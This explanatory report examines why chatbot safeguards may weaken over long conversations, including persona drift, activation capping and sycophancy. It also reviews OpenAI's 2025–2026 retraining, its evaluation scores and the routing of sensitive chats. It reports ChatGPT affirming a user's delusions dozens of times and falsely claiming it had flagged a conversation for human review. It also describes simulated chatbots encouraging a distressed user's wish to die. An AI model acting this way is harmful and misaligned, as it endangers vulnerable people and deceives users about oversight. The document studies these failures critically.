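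If the average failure rate is the same, degradation mainly changes when failures happen. At a constant 1 per cent, any ten replies have just under a 10 per cent chance of including a failure. At the rising rate, the chance is about 3 per cent for the first ten replies and 16 per cent for the last ten. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish exposure from degradation just by counting how many long conversations went wrong. They need the failure rate at each stage of the conversation.

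Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If one failure makes the next more likely, the same average rate produces more conversations with no failures and a few with many. The calculation above would then overstate how many users encounter a failure and understate how many failures those users encounter.

Even if the failure rate rose with every turn, that would not prove that a conversation's length weakens the safeguards. Someone whose condition is getting worse may write more dangerous or ambiguous messages late in a conversation, and the model might have failed on those messages just as often if they had come first.

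### Short training examples and the model's own replies

One proposed cause of the weakening is that safety training uses mostly short dialogues. If dangerous requests in training usually come in the first or second message, the model learns to handle them there. The same request after two hundred turns of friendly talk is a different kind of input, so the training may not carry over.

This is conjecture in ChatGPT's case, since OpenAI did not say how long its training dialogues were. It is reasonable, and *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) lists training on multi-turn dialogues as a remedy for models' difficulties with longer exchanges. The survey also lists error propagation among those difficulties.

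One error can lead to another because each reply the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to write the next. Developers first train a language model to continue text in the most likely way. The most likely continuation of a conversation in which the assistant has been cautious is more caution, but once a safeguard has failed, it may be another failure.

The best evidence that models depend too much on their earlier replies comes from ordinary tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, elementary maths, summarising and similar work, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs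 an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4o. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split across several messages. Performance fell by 39 per cent on average, and by about 42 per cent for GPT-4o. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording the instruction did not cause the drop.

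"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested each instruction ten times in a single message and ten times spread over several messages. When the instructions were spread out, the models' best results fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. The wider gap is more worrying for safety, because one bad reply can harm a person in crisis even if the average reply is good.

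The researchers traced part of the problem to models answering too early. A model would fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a full solution, and keep that solution even after the user supplied facts that contradicted it. In a follow-up on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the whole instruction in one message and 59 with the instruction in pieces. When the user repeated all the pieces together at the end, the score recovered only to 77. The model then had everything it needed in the latest message, so the earlier exchange, including its own wrong attempts, was probably still making its answers worse.

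Making the models choose their words less randomly did not help much either when the instruction came in pieces. For GPT-4o, it cut the gap between good and bad runs only from 41 points to 32, compared with a drop from 18 to 3 when the instruction came in one message. Small differences in early replies seem to grow as later replies build on them.

This supports the idea that one lapse makes the next more likely, but it is weaker evidence that models degrade as conversations get longer. In another experiment, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o became unreliable with two pieces, and adding more made no major difference. If safety training behaved the same way, it would weaken in the second turn rather than after hours of talk. No conversation in the study was nearly as long as Adam's, and none tested whether a model would withhold something dangerous.

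In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not from any loss of ability. A method designed to close this gap substantially reduced the drop in several models.

Either account could apply to someone in distress, who is unlikely to describe their whole situation in one message. A model that takes an early question to be about schoolwork or fiction may keep that interpretation even after later messages should have changed it. Better questions about what the user means would help on Liu and colleagues' account, but on Laban and colleagues' account the model would also have to learn to abandon its earlier replies.

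### Early instructions that lose their weight

A developer can also steer a chatbot with a system prompt, which is instructions that come before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. When the model writes each new word, it gives different weights to different parts of the preceding text, a process known as attention. The weights have a fixed total, which is spread over more text as the conversation grows, so the system prompt's influence may fall.

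According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that Meta's Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. They attributed the drift to falling attention to the system prompt.

The finding only partly applies to ChatGPT, because OpenAI was describing the model's safety training, which is not part of the conversation's text. Safety instructions in a system prompt could weaken in the way Li and colleagues describe, but a trained tendency to refuse would have to weaken through some other mechanism.

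A conversation can also outgrow the context window, in which case a simple system drops the oldest text first. If a user wrote in the first hour that they wanted to die, the model might no longer have that message when they ask a seemingly innocent question nine hours later. OpenAI did not say whether this happens in ChatGPT. Dropping old text could also help, by removing an earlier unsafe reply that the model would otherwise have continued.

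Information can lose influence well before the context window is full. Laban and colleagues found that models adjusted their answers too much to the first and last turns and neglected the ones in between. A model would therefore be most likely to neglect a disclosure made halfway through a long conversation.

### Drift from the assistant's character

Some researchers trace the weakness to the character the model plays. A language model learns from a wide range of text and can imitate many kinds of speaker. Later training teaches it to write as one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant. If a conversation draws the model towards another character, it may lose the assistant's habits.

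Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this shift inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internal workings are open to inspection. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, from editor to jester, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model's normal replies, then subtracted the average across the roles from the average for normal replies. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

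The researchers simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character throughout when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. All three models did this, whichever of three other models played the user.

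The conversations on coding were about as long, so length alone cannot explain the drift. Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a reply's position depends mostly on the message it answers, and much less on where the model was before. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability tended to move the model away from the assistant persona, while practical questions kept it close.

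In these experiments, the models' behavior depended on the subject of the user's latest message, which counts against the idea that safety training wears down as messages accumulate. History may still matter indirectly, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because what a user writes depends on the conversation so far. A warm reply can lead someone to disclose more, and the disclosure then moves the model further from its usual character.

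To test whether this drift makes harmful replies more likely, the researchers gave the models a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The further a model had moved from the assistant's usual character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant. Replies close to the assistant's usual character were very rarely harmful.

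Lu and colleagues then examined individual conversations with simulated users in distress. In one, Llama was cautious at first, later claimed a special relationship with the user, and eventually encouraged the user's wish to die. In another, Qwen presented itself as the only companion the user needed and missed a possible reference to suicide. Both models gradually moved away from the assistant persona, which is close to the pattern in OpenAI's example.

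The researchers replayed these conversations with the same user messages but kept the models from drifting. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis and applies this rule as the model processes each piece of text:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the minimum. If the position is below τ, the rule raises it to τ; otherwise nothing changes. With the cap in place, Llama treated the user's suicidal messages as signs of serious distress, and both models suggested contact with other people.

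The replays used identical user messages, so they are good evidence that drift contributed to the harmful replies in those conversations. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers chose a few striking cases. The cap also applied from the beginning, so it changed early replies as well as late ones, and part of the benefit may have come from the model having a better history to continue.

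The results may not carry over to ChatGPT. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none was working as a reasoning model. The conversations lasted fifteen turns, which is short compared with those in the lawsuits. The users were simulated, which is common in this research because outsiders cannot see the companies' data. Pat Pataranutaporn helped run a similar simulation at MIT, based on 18 reported cases of people harmed by chatbot conversations. In MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis*, Pataranutaporn described that simulation as a first step in the absence of better data.

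### Agreement and the Brooks transcript

Training that rewards agreement could make a conversation more dangerous as it grows, even if the model's tendency to agree stays the same. A user suggests something doubtful and the model agrees. The user becomes more confident and makes a stronger claim, and the model agrees with that too, so the beliefs it endorses become more extreme. A reward based on individual replies will not catch this, because each reply may look only slightly too generous. OpenAI made a similar admission about its sycophantic update of April 2025, saying it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions.

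The conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks is the best-documented example. Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) puts the exchange at more than a million words and 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks kept asking whether his discovery was real, and Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that it was.

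Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years, obtained the transcript from Brooks and analysed ChatGPT's messages with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and published. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85 per cent of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent affirmed that Brooks was special. The percentages come from a sample of 200 messages, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

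These figures show how agreeable ChatGPT was, but not whether that changed as the conversation went on. If agreement rose from a low starting point, the transcript would support OpenAI's account. If ChatGPT agreed with Brooks as readily on the first day as on the twentieth, its safeguards had not weakened, and the harm came from three weeks of exposure to a fault that was present from the start. Anyone with the full transcript could check by running the same classifiers on equal samples from each day.

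Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, leans towards the view that length itself has an effect. In remarks to the *New York Times* that appear in Longreads' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* (2025), she said that chatbots in long conversations can have difficulty recognising that they have become absurd and correcting course. Her view fits Laban and colleagues' finding that models stick to their earlier answers, but it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement of ChatGPT.

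Brooks escaped the delusion with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. His conversation with Gemini didn't include the three weeks of agreement that had built up in ChatGPT. But Gemini was also a different model with different training, so the episode doesn't show whether the missing history or the change of model made the difference. Asking the same ChatGPT model without that history would have been a better test.

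Adler recommended that chatbots nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. This goes further than OpenAI's existing break reminders, because a user who returns to the same chat after a break continues with the same conversation history.

### Stored memory

ChatGPT can store details about a user and add them to the text the model works from in later conversations, so a new chat may not be a completely fresh start. If those details include a delusional belief or a description of ChatGPT as the user's closest friend, the model may continue from where the last conversation ended. Memory could also help, by preserving the fact that a user had talked about suicide.

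There is little evidence that memory weakens safeguards, apart from the cases of worsened sycophancy that OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025. The stronger claims are allegations. Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* describes the case of Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. Lines had told GPT-4o about his bipolar disorder and medication. He alleges that OpenAI stored this information and used it to tailor replies that would keep him engaged.

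Lines's complaint does not separate the effect of memory from the effect of his changing messages. He alleges that GPT-4o's replies became less objective as his messages became more abstract and religious, which resembles the pattern Lu and colleagues found in their simulations. He also alleges that GPT-4o responded with affirmation when he first told it, on 1 March, that he believed he was Jesus Christ. If so, the failure did not require a long discussion of that belief, although Lines had by then been using ChatGPT for a year and a half. Comparing replies to the same messages with memory switched on and off would show how much memory contributed.

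### Classifiers that miss what accumulates

A classifier that scores one message at a time should avoid most of these effects, but it can miss a risk that only appears when messages are read together. Suppose a system acts on any message that scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thirty messages that each score 0.4 will all pass. A person who read all thirty might see someone who has stopped sleeping, withdrawn from friends and begun putting their affairs in order. This can happen even if the classifier is as accurate on the last message as on the first.

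ChatGPT's classifiers may or may not have had this weakness in 2025. A lack of context would explain why they sometimes underestimated the severity of content, but other causes are possible.

Judging messages in context is technically possible. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a small feasibility study of an evaluator that checks for signs of one-sided emotional attachment. The evaluator uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to assess each user message and each reply several times, using the whole preceding dialogue. Running such a system on every turn of a very long conversation would be expensive. The evaluator is also a language model working from a long text, so it might have some of the weaknesses it is meant to catch.

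In Brooks's case, however, the problem could be detected from single messages. Adler's classifiers marked most of the sampled replies as problematic, so OpenAI would not have needed a more sophisticated system to notice it. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

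Brooks eventually realised what was happening and told ChatGPT to report itself. It repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. It could not do this, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

The Raines' allegation about the 377 flagged messages describes a similar failure. If it is true, OpenAI's monitoring was still detecting self-harm content in Adam's conversations while the model's own safeguards were failing. Degradation might then explain some of what ChatGPT wrote to him, but not why no one intervened in response to the flags.

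## How ChatGPT was retrained to handle distress

On 3 October 2025, about five weeks after its statement on long conversations, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. It wanted the model to recognise distress more reliably, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. On 27 October, the company described the work in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and published further scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

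The version that OpenAI replaced dated from 15 August, so it was the default model when the company admitted that its safeguards could weaken. The August post did not make clear whether GPT-5 shared GPT-4o's problems. The October scores partly settle that question, because OpenAI ran the same tests on both versions of GPT-5 and the older one did badly.

### Taxonomies, clinicians and the Model Spec

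OpenAI describes a five-step process. The company maps the kinds of harm that could occur, then measures them with tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health experts review its definitions and policies. It then trains the model further and changes the product. Finally, it measures again to see whether the changes worked.

The process relies on detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each one describes the features of a type of sensitive conversation and what ideal and undesired replies look like. OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows only how closely the model follows OpenAI's guides. OpenAI did not include the taxonomies in its post, so other clinicians cannot judge from the post whether the guides are clinically right.

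OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them helped with the retraining. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, some analysed or rated the replies of different models, and some gave general advice.

OpenAI concentrated on three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. It chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common mental health emergencies and tend to be intense. It did not make depression a separate area, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI wanted to detect "aggregate signs" as well as open statements, which could help with risks that no single message reveals. For emotional reliance, the taxonomy separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that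 harms a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

OpenAI also revised the Model Spec. ChatGPT should now support and respect users' real-world relationships, and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress. It should respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The rule on relationships addresses the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family. OpenAI described the changes as making longstanding goals more explicit, which would mean that the August model had fallen well short of a standard OpenAI already held.

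The post includes two sample replies from the retrained model. In one, a user writes that they like talking to AIs more than to real people, and the model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. In the other, after many messages that OpenAI leaves out, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model tells them plainly that no outside force can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or 988.

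Both replies end with a question that invites another message. A counsellor might do the same with someone in a panic, but for a user who already prefers ChatGPT to people, the question works against the advice ChatGPT has just given.

### Three sets of results

OpenAI's headline estimate was that, in live use, the October version of GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted than the August version did. OpenAI also had clinicians compare the October version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, and had automated graders score both GPT-5 versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

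| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies in live use, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated compliance score, August's GPT-5 to October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% to 97% |

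The live-use figures include every reply that did not fully comply with the taxonomies. That could cover a reply that omitted a suggestion to call a friend as well as one that encouraged a delusion. A 65 per cent fall in non-compliance may therefore not mean an equal fall in dangerous replies. OpenAI attributed the fall for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, so some of it may come from changes outside the retraining, such as sending sensitive conversations to other models.

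The clinicians' samples total 1,814 replies, consistent with OpenAI's statement that clinicians reviewed "more than 1,800". The percentages are relative reductions, and OpenAI gave no starting rate. For replies about psychosis and mania, a 39 per cent reduction would leave clinicians objecting to about 24 per cent if they had objected to 40 per cent of GPT-4o's replies, or about 6 per cent if they had objected to 10 per cent.

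The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. On psychosis and mania, the graders found that compliance rose from 27 to 92 per cent, so the share of failed replies fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent. The clinicians found a reduction of 39 per cent, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which should have been easier to beat than the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Either the clinicians were stricter than the graders, or the two sets of conversations were quite different. Clinicians' ratings of the August GPT-5 would have helped to settle which, but OpenAI did not report any.

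In the addendum, OpenAI gave separate not_unsafe scores for conversations about self-harm intent and requests for self-harm instructions. The score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for instructions. On these tests, the model in use in August produced disallowed content in almost one in five difficult conversations about instructions, and the updated model still did so in about one in nine.

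The addendum also reports not_unsafe scores, which rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance. The automated scores in the post are almost certainly the same results with the decimals dropped. But OpenAI describes them in the post as the share of replies that comply with its desired behaviour, and in the addendum as the share that contain no disallowed content, a lower standard that even a curt refusal can meet.

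OpenAI launched the August version before it had mental health or emotional reliance tests of this kind. When it later ran them on that version, the model failed almost three-quarters of the mental health test. In the same post, OpenAI claimed over 95 per cent reliability in long conversations, based on a separate test.

### How many people this affects

OpenAI also published its first estimates of how often these conversations occur. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

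The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these small shares to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with signs of emotional attachment. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once. Each figure would be higher over a year, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

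Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported the middle figure as the share of users who "express suicidal intent". OpenAI's wording is more cautious, since an indicator of possible intent may not reflect real intent. But the figure for users counts only explicit indicators. OpenAI's estimate for messages, 0.05 per cent, includes implicit ones, so the number of users who hint at suicide without naming it could be well above 1.2 million.

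OpenAI warned that rare events are hard to count, because a detection system has to trade precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contain the event, and recall is the share of conversations containing the event that the system flags. Making a system more sensitive usually raises recall but lowers precision.

If 150 in every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal intent, a system that catches 90 per cent of them would flag 135. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it would add about 100 false alarms. More than 40 per cent of the people flagged would then not be at risk, and counting the flags would give a rate of 0.235 per cent of users instead of 0.15. A system that missed too many at-risk users would make the estimate too low. OpenAI did not say how large either error was or whether it had corrected for them, and it said the estimates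 might change materially.

The same uncertainty affects the claimed improvement in live use, because OpenAI can only grade replies in conversations it has identified as sensitive. If its system misses people who speak about suicide indirectly, the replies they receive aren't counted. The model might well miss the same hints, in which case the uncounted conversations would include some of those it handled worst.

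### Test conversations, graders and raters

OpenAI built the new tests around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal replies. This makes the tests more informative about difficult situations, but it also lowers the old model's score. If two equally reliable models each failed in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, and 50 of those failures overlapped, then on a test made up of the first model's 100 failures, the first model would score zero and the second 50 per cent.

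OpenAI did not say which models' failures it used to choose the test conversations. If many came from the August version of GPT-5, that choice partly explains why that version scored only 27 per cent. It is unlikely to explain all of the rise to 92 per cent, because the October model is an update of the August one and would probably have failed in many of the same places without effective retraining. A greater worry is that OpenAI may have trained the new model on conversations much like those in the test, which would make its progress look broader than it was. The post does not describe how the training and test conversations differed.

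Language models graded the automated tests. Such graders can give higher scores to replies that sound confident or apologetic, whatever their content. A model trained to respond gently to distress will use a lot of careful, sympathetic phrasing, which may raise its scores in the same way. OpenAI did not report how often the graders agreed with clinicians, which would have helped address this problem.

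Two clinicians rating the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI called fair reliability. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies they approved, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each approved 80 per cent of replies at random would agree 68 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent of the time if they each approved half.

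The clinicians' disagreement doesn't invalidate their comparison with GPT-4o, since random differences of opinion should largely cancel out over hundreds of replies, though a systematic preference would not. OpenAI called the clinicians independent, but they came from its own network, some of whose members had written the ideal replies, and it did not say whether the raters knew which model had written each reply. The disagreement also makes a score of 92 per cent less meaningful. If two experts disagree about roughly a quarter of replies, an automated grader's scores for those replies have to favour one view of good care over another.

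*Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations*, an outside study comparing GPT-4o with later models, including the smaller GPT-5-mini, found that crisis detection improved with each generation but the safety of the models' advice declined. In a scenario about a minor and self-harm, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 out of 10 on crisis detection during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The researchers describe a change from a cautious model that missed crises to an alert one that sometimes says too much. They did not test the October update, but their result is a reason to score crisis detection separately from the response that follows.

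### The November rescoring and GPT-5.1

On 12 November, 16 days after the earlier addendum, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). It included new scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, as well as scores for their successor, GPT-5.1 Instant.

| Category (not_unsafe) | August version, scored in October | August version, scored in November | October version, scored in October | October version, scored in November | GPT-5.1 Instant |
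|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

In October, OpenAI reported that the update roughly halved failures on self-harm intent, but in November the two versions had identical scores to three decimal places. OpenAI did not explain the result. The match could be a coincidence or even a clerical error. OpenAI may also have changed the test conversations or the graders, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

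Rescoring the same August version changed its emotional reliance score even more, from 0.507 to 0.688. That 0.18 difference is larger than many of the differences between models that OpenAI has reported as progress. The gains on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm instructions remained after the rescoring, so they are better supported than the gain on intent.

GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than the October model on both self-harm categories but worse on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI called the declines slight, which is fair for the scores, but the failure rate doubled on mental health, from 5.6 to 11.7 per cent, and roughly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. OpenAI described the new model as more conversational than the last. A warmer manner might encourage attachment, but OpenAI did not suggest that this was the cause.

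OpenAI also had results from A/B tests, in which some users receive a new model and others keep the old one. The new model seemed to do slightly better on mental health, worse on emotional reliance and the same on self-harm. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in these results because bad replies are rare and the tests were fairly small. It released the model and promised to keep investigating.

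In the same document, OpenAI described its offline tests more fully. They typically use a very long conversation in which an older model has already given bad replies, and the tested model has to write a safe one next. This is a demanding test of whether a model continues earlier mistakes, but it is less useful for measuring how often the model would make the first mistake.

### Scores in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was also using a second kind of test, in which a simulated user talks to the model and adapts to its replies. The older tests use a fixed conversation and grade only the final reply. In the simulations, OpenAI grades every reply and reports the share that do not violate its policies. A conversation with one bad reply and twenty good ones would score about 95 per cent, so these scores can be high even when many conversations contain a failure.

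OpenAI published simulation scores for ChatGPT's default models in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update released on 6 August. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had updated in May and June.

| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 0.839 | 0.965 | 0.996 |
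| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.852 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.901 | 0.961 | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.911 | 0.965 | 0.977 |

Scores on mental health and emotional reliance stayed above 0.96 throughout. Self-harm was the weakest category for every model. The June update raised the self-harm score from 0.852 to 0.967, but over half of that gain was gone two months later with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's replies violated the self-harm policy about three times as often as those of the model it replaced, a difference that OpenAI acknowledged was statistically significant. The two models scored almost the same on the older, fixed test of self-harm, 0.937 and 0.934, so that test alone would not have shown the decline.

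OpenAI released the new models anyway. It wrote that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments, and that it would look into why these results differed from the simulations. The simulations deliberately use hard cases, so the models' replies may not have become worse in live use. But the company had acknowledged with GPT-5.1 that its online tests were too small to measure such rare failures precisely, so finding no increase is weak reassurance. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, but it evidently did not consider a significant decline in performance on self-harm serious enough to block this one.

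In the same card, OpenAI published its first separate scores for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm and 0.921 on emotional reliance, and neither score differed significantly from those of the GPT-5.5 models.

The reasoning models' results had also been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that the models' scores on self-harm simulations rose to 0.977 with GPT-5.4, then fell to 0.856 with the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.947. The August version of Sol scored higher than the July version, but OpenAI tested it at its lowest reasoning settings and warns against comparing scores from different system cards.

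A separate test in the July card comes closer to measuring ordinary use. OpenAI took a sample of real conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow it to use their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. It forecast that disallowed mental health replies would fall from about 0.03 per cent of turns to about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. The October 2025 results gave only relative reductions for live use, not absolute rates.

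The forecast is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier estimate that only 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, because a model cannot mishandle more such messages than it receives. OpenAI may have used a broader definition of mental health, the number of such messages may have grown, or many of the labels may have been false alarms. The company warned that its labels could be imprecise for rare behaviour. It also checked many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes an apparent change more likely to be due to chance.

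Results for ChatGPT's voice mode also depended on the test. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, with the one it replaced. On synthetic prompts, written to cover difficult cases and converted into speech, the emotional reliance score improved from 0.72 to 0.91. On recordings from real users, it fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a change that was not statistically significant. OpenAI explained that real conversations are often more ambiguous and have longer histories. Self-harm scores improved on both sets, from 0.72 to 0.98 on the synthetic prompts and from 0.89 to 0.96 on the real recordings.

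OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also improved significantly on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI had added this kind of indirect signal to the Model Spec a year earlier. OpenAI also reported fewer refusals of harmless requests, so Astra does not seem to have become safer just by refusing more.

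The cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did not show the same improvement in the simulations. OpenAI added their results to the card on 22 September and reported no statistically significant difference from the GPT-5.6 models in any of the three categories.

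## Sending sensitive conversations to a different model

The October retraining improved ChatGPT's default model, but paying users could still choose GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case. On 2 September 2025, a week after its statement on long conversations, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

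### How the router worked

Since the launch of GPT-5 in August, ChatGPT had used a router that sent requests to either a fast chat model or a slower reasoning model, which handled tasks such as hard maths problems. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said the router would also choose a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, when its system detected signs of acute distress.

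OpenAI wrote that the router chooses a model "based on the conversation context", which suggests that it processes more than the latest message, but the company did not say how much more. The exact start date is also unclear. OpenAI wrote in its post that the routing would begin "soon", but Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* quoted the company the same day as saying that it was already beginning.

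By late September users had noticed the switches, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained them in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system that decides for each message whether to switch models. Switches are temporary, so the user's chosen model can answer later messages in the same chat. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks, but according to The Decoder, it did not notify users of a switch unprompted.

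Turley described a broader system than the one OpenAI had announced. The trigger was now any conversation that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", which could include a happy message about a new baby. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch. The replacement could be either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Users found the label "gpt-5-chat-safety" in the technical data that ChatGPT sent to their browsers. The name suggests a fast chat model, so some sensitive messages may not have gone to a reasoning model.

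### Why OpenAI chose reasoning models

OpenAI said it preferred reasoning models because they spend longer working through the context before they answer and because it trains them with a method called deliberative alignment. It said its tests showed that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

Ordinary safety training shows a model examples of good and bad answers, from which it must infer the rules. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, the model also learns the text of the rules. A model first receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes out how the policy applies before it answers. A second model, which also has the policy, scores these examples, and OpenAI keeps the best. It then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining text, so that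 the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, the model practises on new requests, and training reinforces the behaviour that the second model scores highly.

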